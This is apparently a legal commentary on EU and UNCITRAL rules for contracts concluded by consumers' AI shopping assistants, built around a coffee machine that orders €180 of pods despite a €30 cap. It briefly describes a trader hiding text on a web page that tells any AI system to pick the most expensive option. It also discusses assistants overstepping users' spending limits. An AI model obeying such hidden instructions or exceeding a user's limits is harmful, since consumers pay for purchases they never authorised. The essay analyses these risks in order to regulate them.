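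The amount is uncertain too. €180 buys six months of coffee at €30 a month. If he drinks it all, he has lost little except the use of his money for a while. If the pods go stale or he has returned the machine, he could lose most of the price. The supplier might also argue that he should have objected in time. Few people would go to court over such a claim, and the team accepted that consumers could find it hard in practice to get redress. Twigg-Flesner had noticed the gap. On a slide for his Reading seminar, he gave non-conformity as the solution in current EU law, followed by "But: remedies?"

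His position would be better if the coffee company had also supplied the assistant, because he could then try to set his claim for the broken cap against the company's bill. But the company would profit from oversized orders, and the eighth principle would require it only to disclose this conflict of interest, which would not have helped him on the plane.

### The proposed changes, directive by directive

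Article 9 of the E-Commerce Directive obliges member states to let people conclude contracts electronically. The European Law Institute proposed extending it to contracts concluded by automated means, so that a court could not refuse to enforce a contract solely because software had made it. A contract could still fail for other reasons, such as mistake. The Institute pointed to a similar rule in a United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts. It also wanted traders to state whether a digital assistant was concluding the contract, and to publish their terms in machine-readable form.

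The most ambitious drafting was for the Consumer Rights Directive. A new Article 22a would give consumers a right to use digital assistants to contract with traders, and any term restricting that right would not bind them unless legislation provided legitimate grounds for the restriction. Traders could not design or run their websites in a way that prevented the use of assistants, but they could take proportionate steps against manipulative use, such as bots that place many rapid orders for scarce goods. The draft that Twigg-Flesner showed in Reading contained neither exception.

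Both are necessary, but the second will be difficult to apply. Many websites use puzzles to keep bots out, and a puzzle that stops a ticket tout's program will also stop a fan's assistant. The team suggested that an assistant could signal that it was working for a person. A tout's program could send the same signal, so traders would need a way to check it. The team conceded that "manipulative use" was vague and expected legislation to say which uses justified a response.

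A trader could try to use its contract terms to impose restrictions that Article 22a would forbid on its website. To prevent this, the team proposed expanding the Unfair Contract Terms Directive's annex of suspect terms. The additions would cover terms that require consumers to use an assistant, limit them to assistants that the trader has chosen, ban assistants, or apply different conditions to people who use one. The directive also exempts individually negotiated terms from its fairness test, so a consumer whose software negotiated the terms might lose protection that a consumer who simply accepted them would keep. The team proposed letting courts review such terms anyway and treat the negotiation as one factor.

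The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits practices that distort consumers' decisions, but a trader can now mislead the software instead. For example, a web page could contain text, hidden from human visitors, that instructs any AI system to choose the most expensive option. The team wanted to make clear that the directive covers such attacks, and proposed a matching ban in the Consumer Rights Directive.

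The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may soon be replaced by the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026 as part of a package of consumer law reforms (*Digital Fairness Act Proposal*). The Act would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists AI agents acting on people's behalf among the subjects it covers. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say that whether it protects consumers well enough in that area still needs careful study. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions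 on the proposal.

One of the 2023 suggestions would have reduced a consumer right. EU legislators had just agreed that people who buy financial services online can ask to deal with a human being. The team suggested considering a minimum contract value for this right, because the right limits automation and could keep start-ups out of the market. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with a test that allows no loss of current protection, although member states had not yet begun to apply the right.

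For the Consumer Sales and Digital Content Directives, the team proposed clarifying that goods with a pre-installed digital assistant are goods with digital elements. It also urged the EU to reconsider its reluctance to legislate on damages. Without a right to damages, the man with the coffee machine might get his software repaired but still have to pay for the pods. The EU could create a general right to damages for losses caused by non-conformity or, if that interfered too much with national law, a narrower one for digital assistants. The Package Travel Directive, which already gives travellers a right to compensation, offered a precedent. Even the narrower right would be more than a minor adjustment, since both directives deliberately leave damages to the member states.

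## The 2025 model rules and their reception

In the second phase of its project, the European Law Institute proposed Article 22, which could release the man with the coffee machine from his €180 bill instead of leaving him to recover the money from somebody else. The article is part of the Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts, which the Institute's Fellows adopted on 15 April 2025. The Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) describes 25 articles with commentaries, in five chapters: general principles, the design of assistants, their supply to consumers, algorithmic contracts, and suppliers' liability to third parties. The rules are a model for legislators and have no legal force.

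Twigg-Flesner was one of four reporters, with Christoph Busch, Marie Jull Sørensen and Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, and describes himself as the project's "person-with-the-file". He said that drafting had not been easy because it was unclear what the technology could do.

### Control, conflicts and warnings

Sørensen presented the main provisions at a webinar in June 2025, which the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises. Article 6 requires suppliers to have consumers confirm each purchase (the confirmation model), give them a chance to object to it (the objection model), or let them opt out entirely. The project team had preferred the objection model in 2023, but Article 6 accepts either. A consumer whose coffee is ordered automatically, and who cannot respond during a long flight, would come home to no coffee under the confirmation model and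 possibly to far too much under the objection model.

Opting out could mean refusing automated purchases altogether or waiving the check on each one, and the Institute's summary fits both readings. Waiving the checks would suit people who don't want to think about routine purchases such as cat food, but it would also remove much of the control that justified binding them.

A supplier could also combine the two models. Busch (2026) suggests in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* mandatory "circuit-breakers", which would require fresh confirmation for purchases above a certain value or of certain products. If the coffee machine had needed approval for anything over €100, it could not have placed the March order while its owner was flying.

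Article 12 requires suppliers to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure may not be enough, because a consumer usually can't see how an assistant reached its choice. She may know that her assistant's supplier earns commission from some shops but be unable to tell whether she got a particular kettle because of it. Busch therefore raises the possibility of a duty of "loyalty by design", combined with transparency about commercial relationships.

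Under Article 15, an assistant's supplier must warn its users when it becomes aware of a problematic trader. This makes good use of what the supplier knows, since it may see two hundred missing parcels when an online shoe shop takes payments and delivers nothing, while each customer sees only their own. But a duty that depends on awareness gives the supplier some reason not to look for problem traders. It would also help if the assistant stopped buying from the shop, since people who delegate their shopping may not read warnings.

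### Article 22 and the €180 coffee order

In 2023 the project team treated even the assistant's wholly unanticipated decisions as the consumer's own in relation to the trader. According to the European Law Institute, Article 22 of the 2025 model rules restricts this attribution when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations, which protects consumers in cases of "malfunction or overreach".

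The outcome then depends on whose expectations count. The man reasonably expected his machine to keep to the €30 monthly limit he had set. The coffee company couldn't see the limit and had no reason to find a €180 order strange. If only the company's expectations mattered, Article 22 would not help him. Article 22 is more naturally read as referring to what someone in his position could expect from the assistant. This reading also better explains an objection raised at the webinar that the rules might be unfair to traders, because traders would have little to complain about if they lost only the sales they had reason to doubt.

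On that reading, the order doesn't count as his. The company can't claim the €180, or must refund it if he has already paid, and he would presumably have to send back the pods. He no longer needs to withdraw within fourteen days, argue about whether a coffee machine counts as goods with digital elements, or find a right to damages in national law. He would need the digital assistant contract only to get the machine repaired.

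The coffee company now bears the loss, since it has packed and shipped pods for nothing. The chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties matters here, because a trader who has lost a sale through a faulty assistant is an obvious claimant. The cost would then fall on the same firm as in 2023, the one that failed to enforce the spending cap, but the coffee company, rather than the man, would have to pursue that firm. That is better for him, and probably for deterrence too, since a company that meets the same fault fifty times has more reason to sue than a person who meets it once.

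The company could reply that he received a notice and did not object, but that should not automatically decide the case against him. If silence after a notice always did so, Article 22 would protect hardly anyone whose supplier had chosen the objection model. It is harder to deal with a buyer who regrets an order and invents a malfunction, because the company can't check what limit he set. A court would need a reliable log of his instructions, kept by someone other than him.

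Article 22 also gives consumers no general right to escape bad purchases. Suppose the machine had spent €28 on a flavour he dislikes because it was on offer. He didn't want the pods, but an assistant that looks for bargains can be expected to choose some poor ones. The consumer whose assistant misread the presents she bought for friends falls somewhere between these cases.

### UNCITRAL's more cautious rule

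The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) had already dealt with unexpected purchases in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law mainly covers trade and leaves consumer protection law in place, but it illustrates how the coffee order would be treated under a rule that gives more weight to the other party.

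Article 7 lets the parties agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not prevent this. The order is therefore attributed to the man. Article 8 stops the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

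The man meets the first condition but probably fails the second. The coffee company had no idea that anything was wrong, so he has to pay. He would have a stronger case if the machine had ordered €30 of pods from the same company on the first of every month for a year, because a sudden order six times as large might have alerted the company to a mistake.

Even this limited protection might not apply, because Article 8 is optional. During the drafting, delegates thought a separate provision was unnecessary and possibly harmful if it interfered with national contract law. But they accepted that some countries might find it useful, so UNCITRAL put it in square brackets for those countries. Parties can also agree to exclude it.

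The two texts therefore disagree about an error that neither side could see. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system does. That is reasonable for a company that can compare systems, test them and insure against mistakes, but much less reasonable for someone who bought a coffee machine. UNCITRAL also left out the user's relationship with the firm that supplies the system, so releasing the user would have left the loss with an innocent trader, with no supplier to pass it to.

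Article 8 also raises a difficulty that arose in the *Quoine* case. If the seller's software accepted the order at three in the morning, it is unclear what the seller knew. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on determining a party's state of mind from how the system was designed and put into operation, but left the matter to judges. Under the objective half of the test, judges can ask what a reasonable person in the seller's situation would have known, but they would still have to decide whether to assume that person was awake when the software accepted the order.

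### Tang's and Staudenmayer's objections

Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned at the webinar whether treating assistants as "tools" departed from agency law, since the rules give them "agent-like" features. Article 22 does resemble agency law, because it limits what an assistant can do in its owner's name, much as authority limits what an agent can do.

The best reply is that the word "tool" determines who is responsible outside those limits. UNCITRAL uses it too, and explains that automated systems have no independent will or legal personality, so their output must always be attributed to a person. A trader let down by software still needs somebody to sue, and under the model rules that is the supplier. The rules also seem to depart from agency law in the consumer's favour. If Article 22 depends on the consumer's expectations, a shop can no longer rely on her having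 made the assistant appear authorised.

This reply makes Tang's concern about fairness to traders more serious, because the shop loses a sale that looked normal. The participants discussed insurance and the idea that suppliers are the "best risk avoiders", meaning that they can prevent such errors most cheaply. That is a good reason for suppliers to bear the final cost, but the shop must first recover the money from them. If the supplier is insolvent or on another continent, the shop is left with the loss, even though the consumer, not the shop, chose the assistant. The strongest argument for accepting this is that a shop can spread occasional losses over thousands of sales.

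Tang also thought that some of the liability provisions might burden suppliers too heavily and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, who heads a unit in the European Commission's justice department, praised the Institute's contribution to legal certainty but warned that some provisions might impose overly rigid obligations.

The Institute answers that the obligations vary with the size of the business. Busch adds that legal uncertainty can itself prevent innovation, because providers may not offer agents in the EU and consumers may not trust the ones they find. This is a good argument for clear rules, but not necessarily for these rules, since UNCITRAL's Article 7 is also clear and imposes no duties on suppliers.

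Evidence of actual harm would help settle how much regulation is justified. But the law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's Digital Fitness Check, a review of EU consumer law, found limited data on consumers' current problems because few consumers were using automated contracting tools. Staudenmayer's caution makes sense for detailed technical duties, which could easily prove wrong. It is less persuasive against Article 22, which applies only after an assistant has gone wrong and places very little burden on a supplier of reliable software.

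### A template for the United Kingdom?

Twigg-Flesner defended the rules under his own name in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law – Disruption or Innovation?*, a chapter he drafted in July 2025 for a 2026 book on UK consumer law that he edited with Devenney. He argues that the rules are innovative and provide a template for developing UK consumer law. He presents them as an example of technology giving lawmakers a chance to innovate too. This view of legislation is more positive than the one in his 2016 chapter, which warned against haste. The two views are consistent if work done in the intervening years has identified the specific problem that he asked lawmakers to look for in 2016.

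A template would be useful because the UK has left the EU, so a new EU regulation would not change English law. Article 22 would also make more difference in England than in Germany, where the law on unintended declarations might already release the cat owner from her delegate's order for 400 tins.

However, the rule would create an odd contrast between human and software errors. Someone who types 400 instead of 40 would still be bound if the shop didn't notice, although she could usually withdraw within fourteen days. If her software made the same error, she might never be bound. UNCITRAL accepts that its own Article 8 departs from its usual policy of applying the same law whatever medium the parties use. The contrast is defensible, because a person can check her typing but can't inspect a learning system. The rule is also the kind of targeted exception that Twigg-Flesner describes in his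 account of legal disruption. If judges began to excuse ordinary typing errors by analogy, the exception would start to displace the general law of mistake.

The chapter also asks how assistants affect consumer autonomy, which he treats as a fundamental question to settle before deciding on new rules. Delegation can increase autonomy, since a person who hates comparing energy tariffs may reasonably choose never to do it again. But it can also gradually reduce her autonomy if she keeps accepting the assistant's choices and no longer knows what she would have chosen.

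He also asks whether the law should still assume that consumers know less than traders. Busch gives some reasons for doubt. An agent can read far more customer reviews, product tests and user forums than a shopper could, so legislators might stop worrying about information overload and require traders to publish more, in machine-readable form. But consumers could still be at a disadvantage to the software's supplier. A consumer's software might process everything published about forty kettles and recommend one without the consumer knowing why. The supplier would be better informed, which is a reason to keep the presumption and apply it to suppliers as well as shops. Shops would also keep some advantage because they have unpublished information, such as how many customers return a kettle.

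### Where the rules stand in December 2026

When Twigg-Flesner drafted the chapter, he saw only a "reasonable prospect" that some assistants would become available to consumers, but they are now on sale. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. The agents can make purchases through accounts that the user connects. CNA reported in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's competing Muse within a month and a half.

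Existing EU law doesn't fit such agents well. The Consumer Rights Directive requires online buyers to acknowledge explicitly that placing an order means paying, usually by clicking a labelled button. If the trader doesn't provide for this, the order doesn't bind the buyer. Busch says it is unclear whether an agent can give the acknowledgement on the buyer's behalf. Some agents deal with shops directly through shared technical protocols, without a button to click. Busch suggests that lawmakers could require equivalents for software, such as a channel through which it can withdraw from a contract.

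In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority addressed agentic AI in March 2026. It enforces consumer law and can explain how existing duties apply to AI agents, but it can't change who is bound by a contract. A British version of Article 22 would need legislation.

In July 2026, Busch urged the European Commission to use its planned Digital Fairness Act to confirm that contracts made through agents are valid, protect agents from manipulation, and settle the problem of acknowledgement. He said the model rules could be a "source of inspiration" for rethinking consumer law more broadly. The Commission's November proposal covers AI agents, but that does not mean it adopts the Institute's rules, and Article 22 is not EU law. Busch belongs to a Commission expert group that is preparing model contract terms for AI contracting, and he expects these to draw on UNCITRAL's Model Law.

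The Institute is also working on contract terms, in a joint project with UNCITRAL that runs until March 2027. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* says the project will combine the Model Law with the structure of the 2025 rules, which makes the project the clearest use of the rules so far. Tang, Busch and Sørensen sit on its advisory committee. Twigg-Flesner is one of its two reporters, as the May 2026 working draft confirms. In that draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) explain that legislation will probably take time, whereas businesses can agree on terms immediately. The Institute has not yet approved the draft.

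The draft begins with contracts between businesses. Suppose a café's stock system buys beans from a roaster under a framework agreement, and one night it orders 180 kilos instead of 30. The businesses can choose among three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

- an action outside the limits stated in their contract;
- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected;
- an action that departs from the settings the user chose in accordance with the contract.

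They can then choose one of four consequences. One option releases the café automatically. Two others require it to notify the roaster promptly, and under one of these it remains bound if it doesn't. The last lets the café object, after which both businesses review the order and may agree to cancel it. This last option protects the café only weakly, because the roaster can refuse to cancel.

The first three options go further than UNCITRAL's Article 8, because the café can escape even if the roaster had no reason to suspect an error. In that respect they resemble Article 22, although the first phase of the project is meant to reflect the Model Law.

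Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner think that some of the terms could eventually work for consumers, once adjusted for the law on unfair terms. But the café and the roaster agreed on their terms before the system placed its first order. The cat owner's delegate buys from a shop she has never heard of, so she has no such agreement with it unless she and the shop both use a platform whose conditions include one.
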